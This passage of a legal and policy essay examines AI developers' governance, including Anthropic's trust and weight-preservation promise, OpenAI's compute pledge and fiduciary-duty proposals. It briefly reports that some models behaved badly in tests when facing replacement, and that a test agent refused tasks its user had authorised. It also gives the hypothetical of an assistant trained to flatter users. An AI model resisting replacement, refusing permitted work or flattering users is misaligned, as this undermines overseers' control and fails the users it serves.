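Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and shareholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this last option a "failsafe" for an untested design and explains that the required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows.

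A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objects that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders dislike. Much depends on the size of the supermajority that shareholders need to override the trust. If 95% had to agree, the trust would be nearly permanent, but a few large investors might be able to reach two-thirds. In October, loops found no override in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent before anyone can convert its share into ordinary stock. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

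If the votes from the founders' new share count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot override the trustees without the founders' help. The founders could then defend the trust against investors, or join large investors to get rid of it. The L.A. Times columnist thought it unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to use their board majority against the founders after deciding that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

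Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone not bound by the mission. According to KSL, the company's filing says directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Those provisions give the board wide discretion, and the trustees could no longer replace directors who used it badly.

### Anthropic's reasons and the theory of amoral drift

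Anthropic cites externalities to justify the design. These are the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over the harm it might do them. Shareholders elect and remove directors, can sue them, and often pay them in stock. Public benefit status lets directors weigh the public's interests, but in Anthropic's view it does not give them enough reason to. The trust therefore acts as "a different kind of stockholder", one without a financial interest.

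Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events. For example, the trustees might check that managers test future models for catastrophic risks or protect those models against theft by foreign states. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer the arrangement as an example for others. Morley and colleagues add that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

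In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that one vote among millions will not decide the sale, feels little responsibility for the result, and takes the money. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and start polluting first. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

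Anthropic has largely ruled out a takeover through share purchases. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have a minority of the general votes and could not remove the trust's directors. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for suppliers, employees and others with a large stake in a company's future profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft and the staff brought him back without outvoting anyone. AI companies are unusually dependent on scarce talent and the resources of large technology firms, so the chapter predicts that Anthropic will also drift toward profit. It recommends that reformers look at everyone the company pays in equity, as well as its traditional shareholders.

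Anthropic's filings support this argument well. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of its stock. They are also two of its main suppliers, and the L.A. Times puts Anthropic's commitments at $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model, they would disappoint shareholders that are also Anthropic's creditors and lease it chips, and no voting rule can make those companies renew the leases on good terms.

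Still, the chapter's claim is only a prediction, and superstakeholders may not all want the same thing. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they can threaten to leave over a broken safety promise as easily as over the dismissal of a chief executive. Anthropic probably lost some sales by restricting releases in 2026, although its managers could have done so without a trust.

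In a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Fried argues that such guardians of a company's mission have harmed investors and undermined the mission they were appointed to protect. Giving Anthropic's trustees more power would address the drift theory's suggestion that they will be too weak to act, but it would strengthen Fried's worry about what happens when they do act.

### Does the legal form change what companies do?

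Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examines the evidence on this question in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a study for the AI Now Institute. The study compares three companies that all say they want AI to benefit humanity. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. Because legal form differs between the companies and has changed over time at OpenAI, Lévesque can compare each form with the company's conduct under it.

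She concludes that the differences have mattered little, and that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. Her main reason is that training and running AI costs so much that developers have to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

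Three companies are too few to separate the effect of a legal form from the pressures they share. A trust might make a company somewhat more careful, but that would be hard to see if competition were pushing every developer to be less careful. Her conclusion also seems too sweeping for OpenAI, whose safety committee has asked for releases to be delayed, though a short delay may be a small sacrifice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

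If Lévesque is right about the cause, a better trust at one company would not solve the problem, because that company would lose customers to less restrained rivals. A law that imposed the same duty on every large developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it could reach.

### Moving ownership to the public

Some proposals would change who owns the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026, would use a one-time tax to transfer half the equity in US-based AI companies to a new public fund. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* explains that the fund would share in the companies' profits and could veto future decisions affecting the technology.

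The fund's veto would matter more than its shares. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $550 billion at the offering price, but half its Class A stock would carry only a quarter of the votes on general matters, and the founders could outvote the fund. With a veto, the fund could block a dangerous release directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The fund's influence over compute would depend on how the law defined an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so to own a share of the chips, the fund would also need stock in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

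The fund itself would enforce its purpose through its votes and veto. If its managers let a harmful release go ahead, the public would depend mainly on Congress and the president to correct them. A citizen would have trouble suing, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury, and disagreement with how the government votes its shares does not qualify.

The fund would also profit when the companies did. A government that came to rely on this income would have a reason to approve a lucrative but risky model, much as Amazon and Google do. It would be what the *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls a superstakeholder, and it would have a veto. Jacobin raises a further doubt by noting that Donald Trump has also floated federal stakes in AI companies. A president who wanted to punish a developer could press the fund to block its products, and the dispute over ABC's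 licences suggests this fear is realistic.

Jacobin instead proposes placing AI companies into purpose trusts, which would each put a public purpose above profit. These would go much further than Anthropic's trust, whose one share earns nothing and whose trustees must respect investors' returns. A trust that owned a company outright could spend the company's profits on its purpose and tell the company to give scarce computing time to medical research ahead of a better-paying customer. Several trusts could also pursue different aims, so no single official would direct them all.

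Getting the shares into the trusts would be difficult. Founders can give theirs away, but outside investors would expect payment, and few buyers could afford a company worth $1.1 trillion. A compulsory transfer would need the same kind of legislation as the Sanders plan.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must be able to. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, the trust document can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if it does not. Anthropic's agreement named the company and its long-term shareholders. A trust meant for the public would need an enforcer with no stake in the profits, such as an attorney general or an independent body with its own budget for lawyers. The trust would also need a narrower purpose than the benefit of humanity. A judge could tell whether a trust for medical research had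 let its company devote its chips to advertising, but would struggle to decide whether humanity had benefited.

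## Two promises: compute for safety research and the preservation of old models

Two AI developers have made promises with much narrower purposes than the benefit of humanity. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety research, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its old models. Both promises resemble duties of conservation, because OpenAI's reserves compute for a purpose and Anthropic's preserves model weights for later. Both companies announced their promises on their websites and named nobody who could enforce them.

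### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. OpenAI called the new team its chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute was not promised to that team alone, as later accounts often suggest.

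OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Managers set its budget every quarter, like other teams' budgets, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the trouble began before Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share of compute was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

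OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking, and what percentage it was providing if not 20% (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). NDTV reported that Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

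These restatements broadened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which could include routine work on current products. Kwon's version also changed four years to "multiple years". Altman's left out the words "secured to date", which made it sound more generous because OpenAI's compute was growing fast.

It is still hard to say that OpenAI broke the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise. Compute that other teams spent on the same problem would also count toward it. The reports show that OpenAI left the team it had presented as its main effort short of compute, but a court would need a more exact promise to find a breach.

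### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers all publicly released models and, "moving forward", all models in significant internal use. Anthropic promises to keep their weights for at least as long as the company exists, to interview each model before retiring it, and to keep a report with the weights. It made these commitments because some users value particular models, researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and some models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks models might have interests of their own.

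The 2025 announcement listed no exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how it wants them to behave, adds one for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. The legal duty is only an example, so Anthropic can decide what else counts as extreme. The constitution also extends the promise slightly, because Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

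Anthropic normally preserves a retired model's weights internally but ends public access to the model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declines to promise the same for every model.

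Anthropic retired eight models between January and November 2026, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*, which still referred to the preservation promise in early December. Nothing suggests that the company has deleted any of these models, but outsiders cannot check. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi praised the promise for going beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

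### Why trust property must be certain

A promise to do something with one's own property does not create a trust. The owner must intend to hold the property for someone else or for a purpose, and must identify it. If the property is not identified, a trustee would not know what to keep separate, and a court would not know what to protect from the trustee's creditors.

Two English cases reached different results on whether a trust can cover part of a larger stock that has not been separated from the rest. In *Re London Wine Co* (1975), customers had paid for wine that the merchant never set apart from its other stock. When the merchant failed, the court found no trust, because nobody could say which bottles belonged to which customer. In *Hunter v Moss* (1993), the owner of 950 shares in a company declared a trust over 50 of them without choosing which. The Court of Appeal upheld the trust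 because the shares were identical. American law also requires that trust property already exist and be either definite or identifiable by a court. In *Brainard v. Commissioner* (1937), a federal appeals court held that a man could not create an immediate trust over the profits he hoped to make from trading shares the following year.

Suppose a developer promises "20% of the compute we have secured to date" and sets 1 July as the date for counting it. On that day, the developer owns 60,000 of the 100,000 chips it is using and rents the other 40,000. It has also ordered 50,000 more.

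| What the developer has on 1 July | Chips | 20% | What it could hold in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 60,000 | 12,000 | The chips, subject to any lender's claim |
| Leased machines with serial numbers and two years left | 25,000 | 5,000 | Its rights under the lease, if the lease allows |
| Cloud capacity on machines the provider may swap | 15,000 | 3,000 | Its right to the service, if the contract allows |
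| Chips ordered but not delivered | 50,000 | 10,000 | Its rights against the seller, but not yet the chips |

If "secured" means owned, the promise covers 12,000 chips. It covers 20,000 if rented chips count, and 30,000 if chips on order count as well. The developer cannot put the rented chips in trust because it does not own them, and a trust over its rights under the lease would end halfway through a four-year promise.

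A trust over 12,000 of the 60,000 owned chips might be valid under *Hunter v Moss* if the chips were all the same. But a real fleet mixes old and new chips, and chips wired into one large cluster can train models that scattered ones cannot. The developer could hand over its 12,000 worst chips and claim to have complied. The New Yorker's report about old hardware suggests this is a practical concern.

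It is also unclear how the promise applies over time. If it reserves 20,000 chips around the clock for four years, it provides about 701 million chip-hours. If it means 5% a year, it provides about 175 million over the four years, which is as much as the stronger reading provides in one year. The hours also have to arrive on time, because an unused chip-hour is lost.

The fixed inventory date makes the promise easier to enforce, because an auditor can count the chips once and the number never changes. It also means that the reserved share shrinks as the developer adds chips. If the developer doubles its fleet every year, it will have 800,000 chips after three years, and the 20,000 reserved chips will be 2.5% of the total.

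OpenAI's pledge was dated 5 July 2023, but it did not list the compute it covered or define "secured". OpenAI could have cured that uncertainty by supplying both. The more basic obstacle to treating the pledge as a trust is the lack of intention to create one. Nothing in the announcement suggested that OpenAI had stopped owning any of its compute for its own benefit, and its managers kept reallocating that compute every quarter.

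By contrast, Anthropic's promise concerns property that is easy to identify but has no clear beneficiary. A set of weights is a particular file, and the United States Supreme Court noted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be trust property. But Anthropic also remained full owner. Users and researchers get no access, and the law does not recognise a model as a person who can be a beneficiary. A purpose trust for preserving the files would be possible, but Anthropic would have to create one and name an enforcer.

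### Contract, reliance and consumer law

A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise. Readers of a company's website give nothing for the promises they read there, so they normally could not sue to enforce them. The Superalignment team could not have sued either, because a department has no legal existence apart from the company. An individual researcher could have asked for a guaranteed amount of compute in an employment contract, but would have needed unusual bargaining power to get it.

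Under promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it, the company had reason to expect that reliance, and refusing to enforce the promise would be unjust. OpenAI's announcement strengthens the case for using this rule, because it mentioned the 20% and then invited researchers to apply. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to join the team could argue that OpenAI meant the pledge to attract people like them.

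OpenAI could still object that its promise was too vague to rely on. Even if the claim succeeded, a court would probably award the researcher lost pay and be very unlikely to order OpenAI to hand over chips. An outside researcher would have more trouble relying on Anthropic's promise. A laboratory might plan a ten-year study of Claude models, but Anthropic promised to keep the weights, not to let the laboratory use them.

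Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power to hold companies to promises that no law required them to make. In 2000, for example, it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for offering to sell customer data that the company had promised in its privacy policy never to share.

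Toysmart's customers had given it their own data, whereas few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker divides its chips between research teams. The FTC would also have to show that OpenAI's statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, and a later change of plans does not necessarily show that. The 2024 restatements are easier to challenge on this point because OpenAI made them after the reported refusals, but the FTC would struggle to prove them false without an agreed way to measure the 20%.

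The clearest case of deception would be if Anthropic deleted a retired model's weights and kept telling customers that it had preserved them. That would be a false statement of present fact, and it might matter to a subscriber who hoped the model would return. The FTC could order Anthropic to stop making the claim, but an order could not restore the weights if no other copy existed. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC's statute. They can sue under California's consumer law, but only if the deception cost them money or property.

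A legislature can also penalise companies that break their own promises, as California's SB 53 does for published safety frameworks. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its framework for complying with SB 53 separate from its voluntary safety policy, which may go further than the law requires.

### What each promise costs to keep

In the example, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the stronger reading of the 20% promise would cost about $1.4 billion over four years and the weaker one about $350 million. The developer gives up the most when compute is scarcest, because it must then delay a product or turn away customers to keep the promise. The pressure to break the promise is therefore greatest when the researchers most need it kept.

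Anthropic calls preservation a "small and low-cost" step. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes, and one large hard drive can hold several copies. Guarding the copies against theft for decades will cost more than storing them. The main expense is keeping models in service, which Anthropic estimates rises roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Anthropic has promised preservation, the cheaper step, but kept its discretion over whether models stay in service.

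### How to draft a binding version

The developer with 100,000 chips could make its promise binding by signing a supply contract with an independent charitable trust that funds safety research. The trust would own the right to receive computing time. It would not own any chips, so the developer could replace them or move the work to rented ones without disturbing the trust. The main terms might be:

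1. The developer supplies 43.8 million chip-hours each quarter, the output of 20,000 chips running continuously. The chips must be H100s or faster, and at least half the time must be on clusters of 4,000 chips or more.
2. The obligation starts on 1 July and lasts four years. No internal budget decision or reorganisation suspends it.
3. The trust gives the time to researchers, inside or outside the developer, who study how to control highly capable AI systems.
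4. An auditor, whom the trust chooses and the developer pays, certifies the inventory, checks the usage logs and publishes the results every quarter.
5. The developer makes up any shortfall in the next quarter. If it fails, it pays what replacement computing time costs, and the trust may ask a court to order delivery.

The third term matters because a safety team may not last. The Next Web describes several senior safety figures at OpenAI who left or lost their posts in reorganisations after the Superalignment team ended. An outside trust survives such changes and can sue to enforce the contract. The trust should also give the developer something in return, such as early access to the research, so that a court does not treat the contract as an unenforceable promise of a gift.

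The developer should be free to sell time that the researchers do not need, as long as the researchers can reclaim capacity at short notice. The payment for hours the developer fails to deliver has to approximate the trust's real loss, because American courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties. The trust might find no large cluster to rent with that money during a shortage, so the draft also includes an order for delivery.

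The developer could still go bankrupt. The trust would then be one creditor among many unless it also had a claim on the developer's own chips, and lenders might already have a claim that takes priority. The trust could ask for a cash deposit large enough to buy a few months of computing time elsewhere.

Anthropic could deposit an encrypted copy of its old weights with an independent custodian, along with the software needed to run them. Splitting the decryption key between the company and the custodian would reduce the added risk of theft. An auditor could check every year that the file is intact by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original fingerprint, without reading the weights. The agreement would list the permitted reasons for deletion and give a named research body the right to sue.

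The custodian matters most if Anthropic fails, because the firm part of Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. Creditors could then sell the weights to the highest bidder or stop paying to store them. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to transfer the deposited copy to a purpose trust while the company was still solvent. The trust would need limits on who could use the copy and enough money to store and secure it.

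## Bills and proposals for fiduciary duties to AI users

Several recent bills and articles propose that AI companies owe fiduciary duties to their users. These proposals avoid the main difficulty in treating compute holders as trustees, which is that the public never entrusted the chips to them. Users do entrust AI companies with private facts in conversation, and they increasingly give software agents their passwords, payment cards and permission to act. A duty based on this relationship is easier to justify than a duty to the public, but it protects fewer people.

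### Balkin's information fiduciaries

The idea is older than chatbots. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy, credits Ian Kerr with first suggesting, in 2001, that some online service providers were fiduciaries of their users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known version in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) and later essays. His argument has four steps:

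1. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive facts about people who depend on them and cannot easily check their work. The law therefore makes them owe those people care, confidentiality and loyalty.
2. Digital companies also learn sensitive facts about people who depend on them, and users know very little about what the companies do with those facts.
3. The law should therefore treat these companies as information fiduciaries, with special duties over the information they obtain through the relationship.
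4. The government may restrict what a professional does with a client's secrets more than it may restrict a stranger's speech, so a privacy law in this form has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

The constitutional step matters because American courts sometimes treat limits on the use of data as limits on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, Balkin claimed only that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of others. He also accepted that a search engine would not owe its users everything a doctor owes a patient.

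In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard suggested that companies could accept these duties voluntarily in return for federal protection from conflicting state laws.

### Loyalty to users and to stockholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia criticized the comparison with doctors. A doctor earns fees by treating patients and does not normally profit from making them sicker. Facebook, their main example, earned its money from advertisers and earned more when users stayed longer and revealed more about themselves. Its directors also owed duties to its stockholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance quotes Khan and Pozen's worry that a duty to users would put these directors in an "untenable position", because they would have to breach one duty to perform the other.

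*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) also raises a political objection, warning that the proposal could encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of online platforms and lead people to give up too early on stronger regulation. Lawmakers who had named Facebook a fiduciary might feel that they had also dealt with its market share.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, an essay introduced in the law blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020). He argued that directors must pursue profit within the law, so they do not wrong stockholders by complying with a statute that requires loyalty to users. Otherwise, any costly regulation would conflict with corporate law. He also presented the duties as an addition to competition law, not a substitute for it.

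*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) supports him with the example of financial services. A listed fund manager has stockholders, yet it may not trade ahead of its clients to increase its own profit. If Khan and Pozen's argument were right, it would also undermine that ordinary rule.

The legal part of the objection therefore fails, provided the statute makes clear which duty prevails. OpenAI's agreement with California did this for safety decisions by requiring directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The practical part still applies, because a company that depends on advertising will interpret a vague duty of loyalty as narrowly as it can. Fund managers obey their duty of loyalty partly because regulators inspect them and the rules on conflicts of interest are detailed.

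### Why Marks thinks AI is different

The idea has had little success in law. According to a post at the LPE Project, no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law when Khan and Pozen's critique appeared. Congress did not pass Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services.

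William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and users made vulnerable by their trust. Unlike someone scrolling through a social network, someone who asks an AI adviser how to invest an inheritance has given it a job to do, and the company has marketed the product for that purpose.

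Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. An AI system is unusual because it can create a fiduciary relationship by what it says. If a general chatbot tells a frightened user that it will look after her interests, the company that deployed it may acquire a duty it never intended to take on.

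The duties would be loyalty, care and confidentiality, limited to the job the system took on. Loyalty would forbid taking kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. The company could not avoid these duties through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts can begin recognizing them now, without legislation, because courts have long identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts of each case.

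He explains what AI adds more convincingly than he explains why the earlier idea failed. Congress failed to pass many privacy bills in those years, including bills unrelated to fiduciaries, so politics may explain the failure just as well as doctrine does.

### Lange's threshold and four duties

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), by Benjamin Lange of LMU Munich, sets out when a developer becomes a fiduciary. Lange begins with three features of long-term use. The developer has continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare, such as mental health and attention. Users cannot protect themselves against how the developer uses that discretion, and they come to rely on the developer over time.

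Lange requires more than these features, because discretionary control alone does not make an employer its employees' fiduciary. The developer must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. He finds the undertaking in the product's design, since an assistant that expresses constant concern for its user invites trust.

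The undertaking is stronger when the system is built for support or sensitive advice, invites users to share personal information, and is meant for long-term use. A companion easily meets the threshold, and Lange thinks a general assistant does too if someone has used it for months and configured it with personal instructions. All four duties apply to any product past the threshold, but they are more demanding for a companion than for a productivity tool.

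| Duty | What the developer must do | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not put its own or a third party's interests above the user's | Training an assistant to flatter users because flattery keeps them subscribed |
| Care | Make competent decisions and look for harm it could detect | Never checking whether long use worsens some users' delusions |
| Good faith | Change the product only for purposes consistent with the relationship | Altering a companion's personality just to sell an upgrade |
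| Candour | Disclose important facts at the start and when they change | Changing what an assistant remembers without telling its users |

A developer can breach its duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into her own business is in breach even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiaries cannot rely on her judgment. A developer with a conflict of interest must remove it if it can. If it can't, it must insulate its decisions from the conflict, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks insulation is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers, because engagement metrics may be used to train the model.

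The step from friendly design to a legal undertaking is the weakest part of the argument, because companies' contracts are evidence against such an undertaking. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. None accepted fiduciary duties, and all four left the user with most of the risk of relying on the product. Lange answers that fiduciary law can bind people despite their disclaimers. But his paper proposes changes inside companies, not a legal remedy, so it does not establish that a user would win in court.

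Greenwood proposes that agent providers accept specific duties by contract. Some suppliers of legal software already do this, because law firms cannot safely use a service that puts the confidentiality of client documents at risk. In a trial of such a contract using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, another language model judged 33 of 40 consumer responses satisfactory. One recurring failure was refusing tasks the user had authorised. The sample is small, but it shows that excessive caution can also breach a duty to a user.

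### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. It would place obligations on companies that provide AI agents and on large online platforms, defined as consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to let a user's agent do what the user could do there.

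The draft calls such software a "custodial user agent", which a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf. Its provider must register with the FTC before the agent gets access. Someone who runs an agent only for personal use also counts as a provider. The draft therefore covers an assistant that buys plane tickets, but not a chatbot that only answers questions. It does not bind a company merely for holding chips or weights.

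The agent must:

- protect the user's data and use it only for the delegated service, never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
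- keep its authority to itself unless the user specifically allows a transfer, in which case the recipient owes the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or user consent can waive or limit any of these duties. This is stricter than ordinary trust law, where a fully informed beneficiary can usually approve a trustee's conflict of interest. Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that providers could still make money from user fees, advertising that does not track people, and possibly sales commissions, as long as the agent does not put its own interests first.

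The text does not make clear who is responsible when an agent violates its duties. The duties fall on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own violation. A separate clause has the FTC write rules for deregistering any provider whose agent has violated the duties. That clause does not mention a pattern, so it is unclear whether one serious violation is enough to hold the provider responsible.

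The FTC would enforce the draft and could seek civil penalties, with each affected user counting as a separate violation. Because the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule exceeds $50,000 per violation, a breach that affected 100,000 people could in theory cost more than $5 billion. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

Independent bodies may certify agents, and the FTC must presume that a certified agent complies unless evidence shows otherwise. A certifier cannot earn most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could earn all of it from five providers in equal shares, and would then have little reason to fail any of them.

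Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate bill record). It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The firm says the introduced version contains similar non-waivable duties but does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

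### India's data fiduciaries

Warner's draft does not use the word "fiduciary", although his office describes the obligations as "fiduciary-like". India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, does use the word. It calls any person who decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the individual whose data it is a "data principal". European law uses the word "controller" for much the same role as the data fiduciary.

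A data fiduciary's duties are mostly those of ordinary data protection law. It must have consent or another permitted ground for processing data, take reasonable security precautions, report breaches, erase data it no longer needs and handle complaints. It may not direct targeted advertising at children. The government can designate larger or riskier companies as "significant" data fiduciaries, which must also appoint an independent auditor and assess the effects of their processing.

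The Act contains no general duty to put the individual's interests first. A 2018 draft by an expert committee would have required fair and reasonable processing that respected the individual's privacy, but the final law dropped that clause. A company can therefore profile adults for advertising with their consent and still meet its duties as a data fiduciary.

The Data Protection Board of India can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but the money goes to the state, and the Act gives injured individuals no compensation. The Act also places duties on individuals, who can face a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees for filing a frivolous complaint.

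Rules that the Indian government issued in November 2025 come closer to creating a real fiduciary. They require "consent managers", registered companies that help people give and withdraw consent, to act in a fiduciary capacity and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want people's data. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 takes a similar approach to data intermediaries, which *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites as fiduciaries. In both cases, lawmakers found it easier to demand loyalty from an intermediary than from a company that profits directly from the data. A compute statute that called Google or Microsoft a "compute fiduciary" would add nothing unless it also specified the duty.

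### People outside the relationship

Fiduciary duties to users begin when someone becomes a user. A doctor must be loyal to existing patients but can usually decline new ones, and an AI developer with the same duties could likewise refuse a researcher access. It would owe the researcher no fiduciary duty, because the researcher has entrusted it with nothing. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, proposes in a policy brief that both developers and deployers of AI agents be fiduciaries, but it also limits their loyalty to the delegated task.

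Warner's draft addresses refusal through the platform's duty to admit agents rather than the agent's duty of loyalty. The platform must offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and any fee must be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing it. AI services count as platforms if they are large enough, so a chatbot with 60 million American subscribers would have to accept a subscriber's own agent. But the agent would get no more access than its user has, so a person without an account, or without access to a restricted model, could not gain that access through an agent.

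Loyalty is also a poor guide to dividing capacity among existing users. When Anthropic limits use at peak hours, it cannot give each subscriber the service that would be best for that subscriber. Trust law would require impartiality, but Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. A subscriber might have a stronger complaint if the developer moved chips from serving customers to training its next model. The developer could reply that the subscriber had bought a fixed allowance and received it.

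Future generations are further outside the fiduciary relationship, since no developer has undertaken to serve people who do not exist yet. Lange's duty of good faith could even favour present users over later ones. A developer would have to give people who rely on a product a justification for major changes, which would make it harder to retire an old model and free its chips.

Warner uses other bills to protect the public. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment. Another bill would make a federal tax benefit for AI data centres conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards. That condition is closer to a duty of conservation than anything in the AI AGENT Act, and it does not require anyone to be a fiduciary.

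### When loyalty to a user harms others

Suppose a start-up tells its AI agent to secure 1,000 chips for a training run on Monday. Three cloud providers let customers cancel bookings on the day without charge. Because of the shortage, each has only a 70% chance of having the chips ready, and one provider's delay does not affect the others. Booking with one provider gives the start-up a 70% chance of starting on time, while booking with all three raises that chance to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%.

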